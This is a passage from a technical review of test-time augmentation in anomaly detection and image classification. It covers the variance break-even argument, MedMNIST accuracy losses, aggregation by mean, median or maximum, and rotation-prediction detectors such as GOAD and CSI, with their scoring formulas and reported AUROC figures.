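With all variances equal to 1, $D'$ must exceed 1.58 for averaging to help with four views, and 1.48 with ten. If $D'$ falls below 1.41, averaging any number of views does worse than using the single original image. Averaging can therefore make up for a loss of up to 29% of the gap, but losses near that limit require a very large number of views.

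A detector whose scores vary less across views has much less to gain from averaging, because there is less noise to remove. If the view variances are 0.25 instead of 1, the break-even gap for unlimited views rises to 1.79. If the original image has no view error, its AUROC is already 92.1%, so averaging can at best match it.

This may partly explain why larger networks tend to gain less. Shanmugam and colleagues found that using the 30 standard views raised ImageNet classification accuracy by 1.7 points for ResNet-18 but by 1.1 points for the deeper ResNet-50.

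### Losses on small medical images

Medeiros (2026) found far larger losses than these in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, which measures classification accuracy, not anomaly detection. The study covers three sets of 28-by-28-pixel images from the MedMNIST collection: PathMNIST (bowel tissue, nine classes), DermaMNIST (skin lesions, seven) and BloodMNIST (blood cells, eight). On each set, Medeiros trained a logistic regression, a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters. Medeiros then replaced each test image with between 1 and 100 transformed copies. The main comparison uses 50 copies, with random flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, blur and colour changes, and averages the predicted probabilities.

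Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The convolutional networks lost the most:

| Dataset | Model | Original image | Mean of 50 views |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PathMNIST | Small convolutional network | 88.1% | 59.6% |
| PathMNIST | ResNet-18 | 87.0% | 55.4% |
| DermaMNIST | Small convolutional network | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| DermaMNIST | ResNet-18 | 74.2% | 75.8% |
| BloodMNIST | Small convolutional network | 94.5% | 79.8% |
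| BloodMNIST | ResNet-18 | 95.7% | 85.7% |

ResNet-18 had both the largest loss, 31.6 points on PathMNIST, and the only gain, 1.6 points on DermaMNIST. That gain is about 32 of DermaMNIST's 2,005 test images.

Contrary to the abstract, most of the detailed results show the damage shrinking as the number of views grows. Replacing the original with a single transformed copy lowered ResNet-18's performance on PathMNIST by as much as 43 points, and averaging more copies recovered some of that loss. This is expected from the break-even argument when the views are much worse than the original, because averaging reduces the noise but the noise accounts for less of the loss than the poorer quality of the views.

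Medeiros attributes most of the harm to batch normalisation, a step inside the two convolutional networks that rescales their internal signals using means and variances stored during training. The networks trained on unaltered images, so the stored values don't fit transformed images. To test this, Medeiros re-estimated the values from transformed test images, which changes the model and so counts as test-time adaptation. With ten views, ResNet-18 on BloodMNIST lost 9.2 points when only transformed copies were averaged, 7.2 when the original was included, and 1.3 when the values were also re-estimated. On PathMNIST, though, re-estimation made the results worse.

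Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation. The logistic regression doesn't use it and still lost 7.7 points on BloodMNIST, and the fully connected network lost 8.8. A broader explanation is that none of the four models had trained on transformed images. The ImageNet networks that Shanmugam and colleagues tested had trained with flips and random crops, and averaging helped them.

In ablations with 25 views, ResNet-18's accuracy on BloodMNIST was 90.1% when only brightness, contrast and blur varied, 88.1% with only flips, rotations and crops, and 85.4% with both kinds together. Replacing the mean with a majority vote or a confidence-weighted average made little difference. Including the original image helped a lot when there was only one transformed copy. For example, the small network's loss on PathMNIST shrank from 37.0 points to 8.6. With ten or more copies, most of this benefit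 was gone because the original makes up only a small part of the average.

The images are only 28 pixels wide, so a 15-degree rotation alters a large share of their pixels. Medeiros trained every model from scratch and reports the main results without any measure of how much they vary between training runs. *When Online Adaptation Hurts* (2026) found that averaging over seven scales and four flips helped a model outline structures in medical scans more accurately, as measured by overlap with the correct outlines, so medical images as such are not the obstacle. Going from 28 views to 36 took 28% more computation and brought no further improvement. This fits the $1/n$ term in the formula, since the eight extra views would remove less than 1% of the original view variance.

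The danger Medeiros found in scoring views unlike anything in the training data should carry over to anomaly detection, because a detector is meant to give such inputs high scores. The size of the losses doesn't carry over, because a classifier makes an error when the wrong class scores highest, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the anomaly scores.

### Noisy copies in anomaly detection

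Cohen, Goldshlager and colleagues (2021) tested that danger in *Boosting Anomaly Detection Using Unsupervised Diverse Test-Time Augmentation*, using tabular data instead of images. For each of eight datasets, they trained an autoencoder on the normal rows and used its reconstruction error as the anomaly score. In one version, they averaged scores over copies of each row with Gaussian noise added.

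The AUROC fell on all eight datasets. It dropped from 95.6% to 61.8% on a set of fetal heart recordings, from 97.5% to 63.7% on the thyroid data, and from 72.1% to 40.6%, worse than chance, on the seismic data. Cohen and colleagues think the noise probably pushed normal rows outside the training distribution, so that they scored as anomalies. In the variance model, $D$ fell sharply.

They then built copies designed to stay within the distribution. For each test row, their method finds the ten most similar rows in the training and test data, groups these into clusters and scores the cluster centres alongside the row. The version that used a learned measure of similarity and seven centres beat the unaugmented detector on all eight datasets, by between 0.1 and 8.8 points, but most of the gains were smaller than the spread over the ten train-test splits. Another version, which used ordinary distances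 and interpolated rows, lost 14.8 points on the vowels data.

The cluster centres summarise the test row's neighbours rather than transform the row itself, so an anomaly surrounded by normal rows is scored partly on normal rows. Cohen and colleagues also varied the number of copies from four to eight on mammography data. Five worked best, but the differences were about one point, and the spread across splits was around five points. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against carelessly chosen augmentations than for any particular replacement.

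### Mean, median and maximum

A defect may be obvious in one crop and absent from the others. Suppose a detector scores ten crops, each with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, and there is no variation between inputs. A scratch appears in one crop and raises its score by 5. The mean of the ten scores rises by only 0.5, which gives an AUROC of about 87% for the mean score.

The maximum does much better. For an inlier to outrank the scratched part, at least one of its ten crops must score higher than the scratched crop. Each crop has a 0.02% chance of doing so, so the chance that at least one does is at most 0.2%, and the AUROC is about 99.8%. The median barely changes in response to a single high score and gives an AUROC of about 60%.

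Now suppose the defect is a slight discolouration that raises all ten scores by 0.5. The total change is the same, but the ranking of the methods isn't:

| Combined score | One crop raised by 5 | Ten crops raised by 0.5 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 87% | 87% |
| Median | 60% | 83% |
| Maximum | 99.8% | 73% |

The mean is the same however the evidence is spread over the views. The maximum discards nine of the ten scores, which helps only if the remaining score contains most of the evidence. Its advantage for the scratch also shrinks when the scratch is faint. If the scratch raises its crop's score by 2 instead of 5, the maximum gives about 77% and the mean 67%.

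Variation between inputs with a standard deviation of 1 in each class lowers the AUROC for the original scratch to 63% for the mean and 97% for the maximum. More crops can also hurt the mean. If only one of a hundred crops shows the scratch, the mean's AUROC is 64% even without variation between inputs, while the maximum's stays at about 99%.

But the maximum is vulnerable to false alarms. Suppose a fifth of the inliers have a speck of dust that raises one crop's score by 5, and the anomalies are the discoloured parts with no dust on them. The dusty inliers nearly always have a higher maximum than the anomalies. The AUROC drops from 73% to 59% for the maximum and from 87% to 79% for the mean.

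Combining different detectors, rather than different views, involves the same trade-off. *DCSO* (2019) cites work by Charu Aggarwal, who found that averaging brings limited gains and that taking the maximum is riskier but can bring larger ones. One compromise is to use both operations in sequence, but it is unclear which should come first. DCSO selects detectors that do well near each test input, and of its two-stage versions, its experiments support only the one that averages first and then takes the maximum. For a similar method, *LSCP* (2018) recommends only the version that takes the maximum first and then averages.

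In image classification, taking the mean over the views is safer than taking the largest output for each class. Shanmugam and colleagues found that the mean performed better in all ten combinations of network and dataset. With an expanded set of 128 views, the maximum performed worse than the unaugmented network in all ten, by more than ten points on CIFAR-100. A larger set of views is more likely to include extreme outputs, some of which are wrong.

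The flower images in the same experiments show a contrast like the one between the scratch and the discolouration. Among 102 kinds of flowers, averaging helped most with roses, probably because every crop shows the texture of the petals. It did the most harm with bougainvilleas, whose distinguishing feature is a small white stamen that many crops leave out. Shanmugam and colleagues therefore learn a weight for each transformation, which requires labelled examples.

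A similar choice arises on inspection lines with several cameras, since a dent on one side of a part is invisible from the other. *Multi-Flow* (2025) reports an AUROC of 95.85% for whole parts, after aggregating the scores from all cameras, and 90.27% for individual photographs. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of aggregation, because the first figure is calculated over parts and the second over photographs. A second camera can also add information missing from the first photograph, unlike a crop of that photograph.

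### Gains on images and video

*Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)* (Feng, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes a second-place competition entry that used test-time augmentation to separate images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from images of other classes. The classifier, EVA-CLIP, has about a billion parameters. It processed each original image and three altered copies, made with rotations of up to 10, 13 or 15 degrees, mild crops, flips and small colour changes.

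Adding the copies to an otherwise identical system raised the AUROC from 79% to 80%. It also lowered the FPR95, the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of the inliers, from 63% to 61%. The published comparison uses whole percentages, but the final AUROC was 79.77%, so the actual gain could be from about 0.3 to 1.3 points. Feng and colleagues also report that the standard deviation of their detection results fell from 2.1% to 1.2%, close to the halving that four independent views would produce, but they don't specify what varied between the measurements.

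The system ran each image through a very large network four times. Scoring 100,000 images took almost 14 hours, or half a second per image. Elsewhere the report gives a speed of 40 images per second, which doesn't fit that total. Feng and colleagues tuned other settings of the system on the challenge data, so a gain of about one point might not hold on new data.

Feng and colleagues averaged the *logits*, the network's raw outputs for each class before it turns them into probabilities, rather than the confidences, and computed a single confidence from the result. Suppose there are two classes and two views, with logits of 4 and 0 for one view and 0 and 4 for the other. Each view gives a confidence of 98%, so the average confidence is also 98%. The averaged logits are 2 and 2, which give a confidence of 50%. Averaging logits therefore lowers the confidence when views disagree about the class,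 which could help to expose an unfamiliar object, apart from any reduction in noise.

*OT-DETECTOR* (2025) moves further from a plain average. It takes 256 random crops of an image. To remove crops of background, it discards those whose predicted class differs from that of the whole image and keeps the 20 most confident of the rest. It then combines their features, giving more weight to the more confident crops. With a standard confidence score and ImageNet as the normal data, this step raised the average AUROC over four sets of anomalies from 90.77% to 91.31% and cut the FPR95 from 42.74% to 38.67%. In the complete method, it raised the AUROC from 92.92% to 94.49%. These results don't show how much of the gain would remain if all 256 crops counted equally.

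*VIDE* (2026) averages the anomaly scores themselves, but over views that vary the text rather than the image. It detects unusual events by comparing short video clips with written descriptions of normal and abnormal scenes. One view uses the full list of descriptions, and each additional view uses a random sample of the abnormal ones. On the UCF-Crime surveillance videos, averaging over these views raised AUROC by 0.22 to 0.55 points compared with the full list alone. Average precision, which depends more on avoiding false alarms when anomalies are rare, rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to luck, since all 20 sets of random samples brought an improvement.

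Transforming the normal reference images can help more than that, as it did for the screws in the previous section. *Flownomaly* (2026) trains a detector on a handful of normal images and their rotated copies. Without the copies, its AUROC fell by 4.0 points on MVTec-AD and by 2.0 on VisA. The rotated images were also used to validate and calibrate the detector, so the loss isn't due only to having fewer training examples. The test image is not rotated, so the gain comes from a broader model of what is normal rather than from averaging away noise.

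## Early detectors that scored an input under known transformations

Three papers from 2018 to 2020 describe detectors that score several transformed copies of an input without averaging one score over them. A program transforms each normal training image in known ways, and a network learns to recognise which transformation produced each copy. Nobody has to label the training images, because the program records which transformation it applied. At test time, the program applies the same transformations to a new image, which counts as normal if the network recognises them.

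### Seventy-two transformations

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, used 72 transformations. Each one optionally mirrors the image, shifts it by a quarter of its width to the left, to the right or not at all, does the same vertically, and then rotates it by a multiple of 90 degrees. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations, one of which leaves the image unchanged. On one-class CIFAR-10, the 5,000 training images of cars become 360,000 images, each labelled with the number of its transformation. Golan and El-Yaniv trained an ordinary classifier with 72 outputs on these images, using cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

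At test time, the network receives all 72 versions of the test image. Let $p(j \mid v)$ be the probability it gives to transformation $T_j$ when it sees view $v$. The simpler of the paper's two scores is

$$n(x) = \frac{1}{72}\sum_{j=1}^{72} p(j \mid T_j(x)).$$

This is a normality score. The network produces 72 probabilities for each of 72 views, 5,184 in all, and the formula uses only the 72 assigned to the correct answers.

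The other score uses all of them. For each transformation $T_i$, Golan and El-Yaniv fit a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1, to the network's outputs on the training images. If the fitted parameters are $\alpha_{ij}$, the score is

$$n_{\mathrm{Dir}}(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} (\alpha_{ij}-1)\,\log p(j \mid T_i(x)),$$

which is the log-likelihood of the outputs up to a constant. This version can allow for regular confusions. Cars face left in some photographs and right in others, so the network can't reliably tell a mirrored car from an unmirrored one. An even split between those two labels is then a normal result for a car, and the Dirichlet score treats it as one.

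Golan and El-Yaniv also tried blurring, sharpening and changes to the brightness curve, but these made detection worse. They suspect that such transformations remove important image features.

### Rotations and shifts

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, tested a simpler detector and a more elaborate one. The simpler detector uses RotNet, a network that predicts only whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. With $R_r$ for a rotation by $r$ degrees, its anomaly score is

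$$s_{\mathrm{rot}}(x) = -\sum_{r \in \{0,90,180,270\}} p(r \mid R_r x).$$

The sum of probabilities is 4 if the network recognises every rotation with certainty, and 1 if it gives every rotation 25%.

The more elaborate detector combines the four rotations with vertical and horizontal shifts of 8 pixels in either direction or none, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 views. The network has three separate outputs, one for the rotation and one for each direction of shift. If $v_{rab}$ is the view with rotation $r$, vertical shift $a$ and horizontal shift $b$, the anomaly score is

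$$s(x) = -\sum_{r,a,b}\big[p_{\mathrm{rot}}(r \mid v_{rab}) + p_{\mathrm{vert}}(a \mid v_{rab}) + p_{\mathrm{hor}}(b \mid v_{rab})\big].$$

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, though it calls the result an anomaly score. The sum is 108 if the network recognizes every transformation perfectly and 33 if it spreads its probability evenly.

Hendrycks and colleagues also added rotation prediction to a normal ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier and included the rotation loss in its anomaly score. The average AUROC over eight kinds of anomalies rose from 91.4% to 96.2%. The change in scoring doesn't account for the whole gain, because the rotation task also changed how the network trained.

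### The argument behind the scores

Why should recognising a rotation have anything to do with spotting an anomaly? The reasoning has three steps:

1. A network that learns to recognise transformations of normal images must learn features of those images.
2. Anomalies lack some of these features, so the network recognises their transformations less well.
3. A low probability for the correct transformations therefore signals an anomaly.

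Golan and El-Yaniv offer some direct evidence that the network learns features of the normal class. They trained a network on handwritten threes, then altered an image of a zero step by step to raise its normality score. After 200 steps, the zero looked like a three. Images of threes hardly changed under the same procedure.

But the network learns only what the task requires, and for some objects it requires nothing. Suppose the normal images are round metal washers, photographed from directly above on a plain background. A washer looks the same after a quarter-turn, so the training set contains four identical copies of each image with four different labels. The best the network can do is give each label 25%, which it can do without learning anything about washers. The score of a perfect washer also carries no information. All four views are the same image $v$, so the sum is

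$$p(0 \mid v) + p(90 \mid v) + p(180 \mid v) + p(270 \mid v) = 1$$

for any network at all. A crack breaks the symmetry, so a cracked washer could score above or below 1, depending on outputs that the training never shaped.

Objects with a clear top and bottom cause the same problem if they appear at random angles, as the screws in MVTec-AD do. If every angle is equally likely, rotated images have the same distribution as the originals, and no classifier can predict the rotation better than chance. The Dirichlet score should work better in both cases, since it treats evenly split predictions as normal and confident ones as unusual.

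Golan and El-Yaniv tested a similar symmetry on handwritten digits, using only two transformations at a time. When eights were normal and threes were anomalies, a network trained to tell images from their mirror images reached an AUROC of only 64.6%. A mirrored eight still looks like an eight, so the network could learn little from the task. With the digits' roles reversed, the AUROC was 95.7%. With eights as the normal class again, replacing the mirroring with a seven-pixel shift raised the AUROC to 91.9%. This suggests that shifting images of washers would work better than rotating them.

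In the comments NeurIPS (2019) published on a related method, a reviewer raised a problem specific to shifts. If the program fills the empty strip at the edge of the shifted image with zeros, the network can recognise the shift from the strip alone, in both inliers and outliers, without learning anything about the object. Golan and El-Yaniv fill the strip with a reflection of the image, which is less obvious but might still reveal the shift.

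Useful features can also come from a network that was not trained on the normal data. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, used one network, trained without labels on ImageNet, to extract features for every task. Simple detectors using these features matched or beat those using a network trained on each task's normal data. Transformation prediction may still teach features of the normal class, but this result makes that a weaker reason to use the method.

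The most doubtful step is the claim that the rotations of anomalies are harder to recognise. A network trained on cars may recognise all four rotations of a photograph of a horse in a field without using any feature specific to cars, because the sky is above the ground, as in many photographs of cars. The training data contains no horses, so nothing in training prevents this. The horse could then score 3.9 out of 4 and pass as normal. A ball on a plain background looks the same in every rotation, so it would score exactly 1 and be correctly treated as anomalous.

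The claim holds more often than the horse example suggests. Cats and dogs both have an obvious upright direction, and Golan and El-Yaniv got 88.6% with cats as the normal class and dogs as the anomalies, and 87.1% the other way round. Hendrycks and colleagues got more uneven results. On one-class CIFAR-10, rotation prediction alone got 94.5% when cars were normal but only 70.0% for cats and 71.9% for planes. Adding shifts raised the score for cats to 80.9% and for planes to 77.5%. The largest gain was for deer, from 77.2% to 92.7%. Shifts give the network a second kind of transformation to recognise, and it may fail to recognise the shift of an anomaly even when the anomaly's upright direction is plain.

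### Distances to a centre

Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, object to the same step for a more basic reason. A classifier's probabilities sum to 1 even when the input resembles nothing in its training data, so it cannot give the correct answer for an anomaly, which is that the view belongs to none of the transformed versions of the normal class. Its outputs for anomalies are close to arbitrary, so their scores have high variance.

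Their detector, GOAD, replaces the ordinary classifier with distances. An encoder $f$ computes features for every view, and the centre $c_m$ is the average of these features over all training images under transformation $T_m$. The probability of transformation $m'$ for a view $v$ is

$$P(m' \mid v) = \frac{\exp(-\|f(v)-c_{m'}\|^2)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-\|f(v)-c_{k}\|^2)}.$$

Training uses a *triplet loss*, which is zero once each view's squared distance to its own centre is smaller than that to any other centre by at least a fixed margin. Bergman and Hoshen added an ordinary classification loss to keep training stable.

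Distances alone don't solve the problem. Suppose there are two centres and an anomaly lies far from both, at squared distances of 100 and 103. The formula gives it a probability of 95% for the nearer centre, as if the match were good. GOAD therefore adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to each exponential, in the numerator and in every term of the sum. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the two probabilities in the example become equal at 50%. If $\tilde P$ is the adjusted probability, the anomaly score is

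$$s_{\mathrm{GOAD}}(x) = -\sum_{m}\log \tilde P(m \mid T_m(x)).$$

The logarithm comes from treating the views as independent and multiplying their probabilities. It gives more weight to bad failures. A view whose correct transformation gets a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the score, while one that gets 50% adds 0.7. If the score averaged probabilities instead, the first view would add only twice as much as the second.

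On images, GOAD uses the same 72 transformations as Golan and El-Yaniv. Rotations and shifts make little sense for a row of a table, so on tabular data GOAD multiplies each row by random matrices, each counting as one transformation. Bergman and Hoshen used 256 matrices for most datasets and 64 for KDD, a large set of simulated network traffic. Fewer than 16 matrices gave poor results. Accuracy levelled off beyond 16, but on the small datasets extra matrices kept reducing the variation between training runs.

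These results are F1 scores, which combine the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The threshold flags exactly as many rows as there are anomalies, so the two shares are equal and F1 is the share of anomalies caught. GOAD scored 98.4% on KDD, 98.9% on a version of KDD with attacks as the anomalies, 74.5% on thyroid data and 52.0% on heart-rhythm data.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the distances. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) used an ordinary classifier instead and got 98.0%, 95.0%, 75.1% and 54.8% on the same four datasets, a clear loss only on the second. Bergman and Hoshen found that the ordinary classifier did slightly better on KDD. The choice of network can matter far more. *Beyond Individual Input for Deep Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data* (2023) ran GOAD with three of its network designs on many datasets. On one version of the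 thyroid data, F1 was 72.5% with the design meant for that data and 17.2% with another. On a set of handwritten digits, the same switch raised F1 from 0.3% to 45.8%.

### Why a matched sum is not invariant

All of these scores have the form

$$S(x) = \sum_{g \in G} q_g(gx),$$

where the function $q_g$ is specific to the transformation $g$. For RotNet, $q_g(v)$ is the probability that view $v$ has been turned by $g$, and for GOAD it is the negative logarithm of an adjusted probability. A sum of this kind is a *matched sum*, because each view goes to the function that expects it. In a plain average, every view goes to the same function.

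Suppose $G$ is a group, such as the four quarter-turns, and replace $x$ by a transformed copy $hx$:

$$S(hx) = \sum_{g \in G} q_g(ghx) = \sum_{k \in G} q_{kh^{-1}}(kx).$$

The substitution $k = gh$ and the set of views are the same as in the proof for a plain average, but the view $kx$ is now evaluated by $q_{kh^{-1}}$ instead of $q_k$. Unless $h$ is the identity, every view is therefore paired with the wrong function, and the sum stays the same only if the functions happen to agree.

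The score can change by the full range of its scale. Suppose a rotation classifier is perfect on cars, so it always assigns 100% probability to the angle at which a car appears. The program rotates a test image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and adds up the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the applied rotation in each case.

| Turn applied | Upright car appears turned by | Probability added | Upside-down car appears turned by | Probability added |
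|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | 0° | 1 | 180° | 0 |
| 90° | 90° | 1 | 270° | 0 |
| 180° | 180° | 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 270° | 270° | 1 | 90° | 0 |
| Sum | | 4 | | 0 |

The upright car scores 4 out of 4, while the same photograph upside down and a car on its side both score 0. The network's predictions have high confidence for all three images, but for the two that score 0, they don't match the rotation the program applied. A low score therefore doesn't always mean low confidence.

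For the four rotations, it is possible to say exactly how far the sum is from being invariant. Add up the sums for all four starting orientations of any image:

$$\sum_{h \in G} S(hx) = \sum_{h \in G}\sum_{g \in G} p(g \mid ghx) = \sum_{k \in G}\sum_{g \in G} p(g \mid kx) = 4.$$

For each $g$, as $h$ runs through the group, $gh$ takes each value in the group exactly once, which gives the middle step. The last step holds because the four probabilities for any one view sum to 1. The scores of an image's four orientations therefore add up to 4 for any image and any network. If the upright car scores 3.7, the scores of its other three orientations add up to only 0.3. If all four orientations have the same score, that score must be 1, which is what a network that has learned nothing about rotation would give.

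Averaging this score over rotations of the test image would therefore be useless, because every image would get a sum of exactly 1 and the AUROC would be 50%. The score can still be averaged over mild crops, because a crop doesn't change which way up the car is, and CSI later combined rotations and crops in this way.

The matched sum is the right score for the machine part that must arrive upright, because it gives an upside-down part the lowest possible normality score. If the part is acceptable at any angle and the training images just happen to show it upright, that low score is a false alarm.

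An upside-down car scores higher under the detector with rotations and shifts than under the 72-way classifier of Golan and El-Yaniv. The detector's rotation output is wrong on all 36 views of the car, but if its two shift outputs were always right, the car would score 72 out of 108. In the 72-way classifier, one label covers the flip, the shifts and the rotation together, so a wrong rotation makes the whole answer wrong. The car would score 0 even if the classifier recognized every flip and shift.

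It is easy to turn the matched sum into a plain average, deliberately or not. *Effective End-to-End Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network* (Wang et al., 2019) introduces E3Outlier, which trains a network on the same kind of task. *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024) describes its three scores. The first averages the probabilities of the correct transformations, as RotNet does. The second uses the largest probability for each view, even if it belongs to the wrong transformation. The third uses the negative entropy of each view's probabilities, which is high when they concentrate on one answer. The second and third scores apply the same function to every view, so over a group of rotations they don't change when the input is rotated. The perfect classifier would give the upright and the upside-down car the same maximum score. *Deep Anomaly Detection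 in Text* reports that negative entropy gives the best results in practice. Because of this invariance, however, it could not flag the upside-down machine part.

### The CIFAR-10 results

These are the average AUROCs on one-class CIFAR-10, as the original papers reported them and as Tack and colleagues later measured them with a single type of network, ResNet-18:

| Detector | Views | Original paper | Rerun with ResNet-18 |
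|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Geometric transformations (Dirichlet score) | 72 | 86.0% | – |
| Rotation | 4 | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Rotation with translation | 36 | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| GOAD | 72 | 88.2% | 85.1% |

The four original figures come from different networks, but Tack and colleagues also copied them into their own comparison, so later readers may take them for results from one experiment. GOAD is 4.9 points ahead of plain rotation prediction in the original figures but 3.3 points behind in the reruns, where the benefit of adding translation also shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.4. The ranking of these methods seems to depend at least as much on the network and its training as on the score.

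Bergman and Hoshen copied the 86.0% from the final version of Golan and El-Yaniv's paper. They argued that a fair comparison with GOAD leaves out the Dirichlet step, since GOAD has nothing like it, and their own rerun without it gave 81.6%. An earlier version of Golan and El-Yaniv's paper had reported 85.2% with the simpler average, and Hendrycks and colleagues list the method at 82.3%. GOAD's lead over the simpler score is therefore 6.6 points using Bergman and Hoshen's rerun, or 3.0 using Golan and El-Yaniv's earlier result.

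## CSI: contrastive training with averaged scores

CSI, short for *contrasting shifted instances*, adds contrastive learning to the rotation prediction of the early detectors. Tack and colleagues train one encoder on both tasks. To score a test image, they take a matched sum over its four rotations and a plain average over random crops, flips and colour changes.

### Training with rotated copies

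Each training step starts from 128 normal images. The program makes four copies of each, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and treats the resulting 512 images as unrelated. It then follows SimCLR in making two random views of every image. Each view is a crop that keeps 8% to 100% of the area, and the program mirrors it half of the time, changes its colours 80% of the time and turns it grey 20% of the time.

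This gives 1,024 views. Each has one positive partner, the other random view of the same photograph in the same rotation. The remaining 1,022 views are negatives, and six of them show the same photograph in a different rotation. Training therefore pushes apart the representations of an upright car and the same car upside down.

Of the 1,022 negatives, 768 are in a different orientation from the view in question. Six of these show the same car, and the rest show other cars. An encoder that gives different features to different orientations makes all 768 less similar to the view at once, which lowers the loss.

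Tack and colleagues add a rotation classifier, a single linear layer on the encoder's output, with the usual cross-entropy loss. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CSI}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}$ is the SimCLR loss on the 1,024 views and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the average of $-\log p(r \mid v)$ over the same views, with $r$ the true rotation of view $v$. A weight on the second loss is possible, but they set it to 1 in every experiment. The contrastive loss uses features $z$, lists of 128 numbers from a small network on top of the encoder, while the classifier uses the encoder's output directly.

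CSI is meant to treat rotated copies as examples of anomalies. But all four rotations, including the upright one, enter both losses in the same way, so the encoder only learns to tell the orientations apart. At test time, the choice of training images to compare each view with makes upright the normal orientation.

Training with CSI hardly harms the features for ordinary classification, a concern that a NeurIPS reviewer raised with Tack and colleagues. When the features were learned from CIFAR-10 without labels, a linear classifier on them reached 90.19% accuracy with CSI and 90.48% with plain SimCLR.

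### The base score

The base score of an image $x$ multiplies two numbers, the cosine similarity to the nearest training feature and the length (norm) of the image's own feature vector:

$$n_{\mathrm{base}}(x) = \max_m \mathrm{sim}(z(x_m), z(x)) \cdot \|z(x)\|,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the training images. This is a normality score, as are all the CSI scores below. Geometrically, it measures how far $z(x)$ extends in the direction of the closest training feature. An image with a norm of 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 scores 9. An image with a similarity of 0.95 but a norm of only 4 scores 3.8, even though it points in a more familiar direction.

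The norm's usefulness is surprising because the contrastive loss depends only on cosines, so doubling the length of every feature leaves it unchanged. Tack and colleagues suspect that making features longer is an easy way to get high similarities. Suppose two views of a car have features of equal length that lie 0.5 apart. If the length is 1, their cosine similarity is 0.875, but if it is 10, the similarity is 0.999. The encoder can therefore reduce the loss by making features longer, without reducing the distance between them.

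This could explain why the norms of training images grow, but not why the norms of anomalies should stay smaller. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper didn't motivate using the norm well, and the case for it does rest mainly on measurements. When Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 images had larger norms than images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other kinds of object. The norm separated the two sets better as training went on.

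CSI also compared detection with each factor alone on three one-class benchmarks. One was CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, and another was ImageNet-30, which has 30 classes of larger photographs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similarity only | 90.12% | 86.57% | 83.18% |
| Norm only | 92.70% | 87.71% | 88.56% |
| Similarity times norm | 93.32% | 88.79% | 89.32% |

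The norm alone beats the similarity alone on all three, although it involves no comparison with the training images.

### Scores for the four rotations

The contrastive score applies the base score to each rotation of the test image, and compares each rotated view with training images in the same rotation. Write $R_r$ for a rotation by $r$ degrees, and let

$$n_r(v) = \max_m \mathrm{sim}(z(R_r x_m), z(v)) \cdot \|z(v)\|$$

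be the base score of a view $v$ against training images rotated by $r$ degrees. The contrastive score is then

$$n_{\mathrm{con}}(x) = \sum_{r} \lambda_r\, n_r(R_r x), \qquad \lambda_r = \frac{M}{\sum_m \|z(R_r x_m)\|}.$$

The weight $\lambda_r$ is one divided by the average norm of the training features at that rotation. If the features of upright cars have an average norm of 20 and those of sideways cars have an average norm of 10, then $\lambda_0$ is 0.05 and $\lambda_{90}$ is 0.1. Without the weights, the upright view would count about twice as much as a sideways one, just because its features are longer.

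The classifier score uses the rotation classifier's logits. Let $\ell_r(v)$ be the logit for rotation $r$. Then

$$n_{\mathrm{cls}}(x) = \sum_{r} \kappa_r\, \ell_r(R_r x), \qquad \kappa_r = \frac{M}{\sum_m \ell_r(R_r x_m)},$$

and the combined score is $n_{\mathrm{CSI}}(x) = n_{\mathrm{con}}(x) + n_{\mathrm{cls}}(x)$.

The simpler score of Golan and El-Yaniv and the rotation scores of Hendrycks and colleagues add up probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of 5, 0, 0 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 15, 10, 10 and 10, but the correct logit, which CSI uses, is 5 in the first case and 15 in the second. A view can therefore get a low classifier score in CSI because all of its logits are low, even if the classifier confidently recognises the rotation. This may partly answer Bergman and Hoshen's objection that probabilities must sum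 to 1 even for anomalies. But cross-entropy training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, so anomalies won't necessarily have low ones.

Both sets of weights make each of the eight terms in the combined score average 1 over the training images. For the contrastive terms, this is because each training image's nearest match is itself, with a similarity of 1, so its score is its norm. A new photograph of a car has no exact copy among the training images, so it will usually score a little less.

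The weights raised the AUROC from 94.28% to 94.31% on CIFAR-10, from 89.00% to 89.55% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.04% to 91.63% on ImageNet-30. Tack and colleagues attribute the tiny gain on CIFAR-10 to the weights for that dataset all being similar. The unweighted version sets all eight weights to 1, which changes both the balance between rotations and the balance between the contrastive and classifier scores, so the experiment doesn't show which change matters. The weights need no labelled anomalies, but they only equalise the size of the terms, so a rotation whose scores are mostly noise counts as much as an informative one.

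### A matched sum inside a plain average

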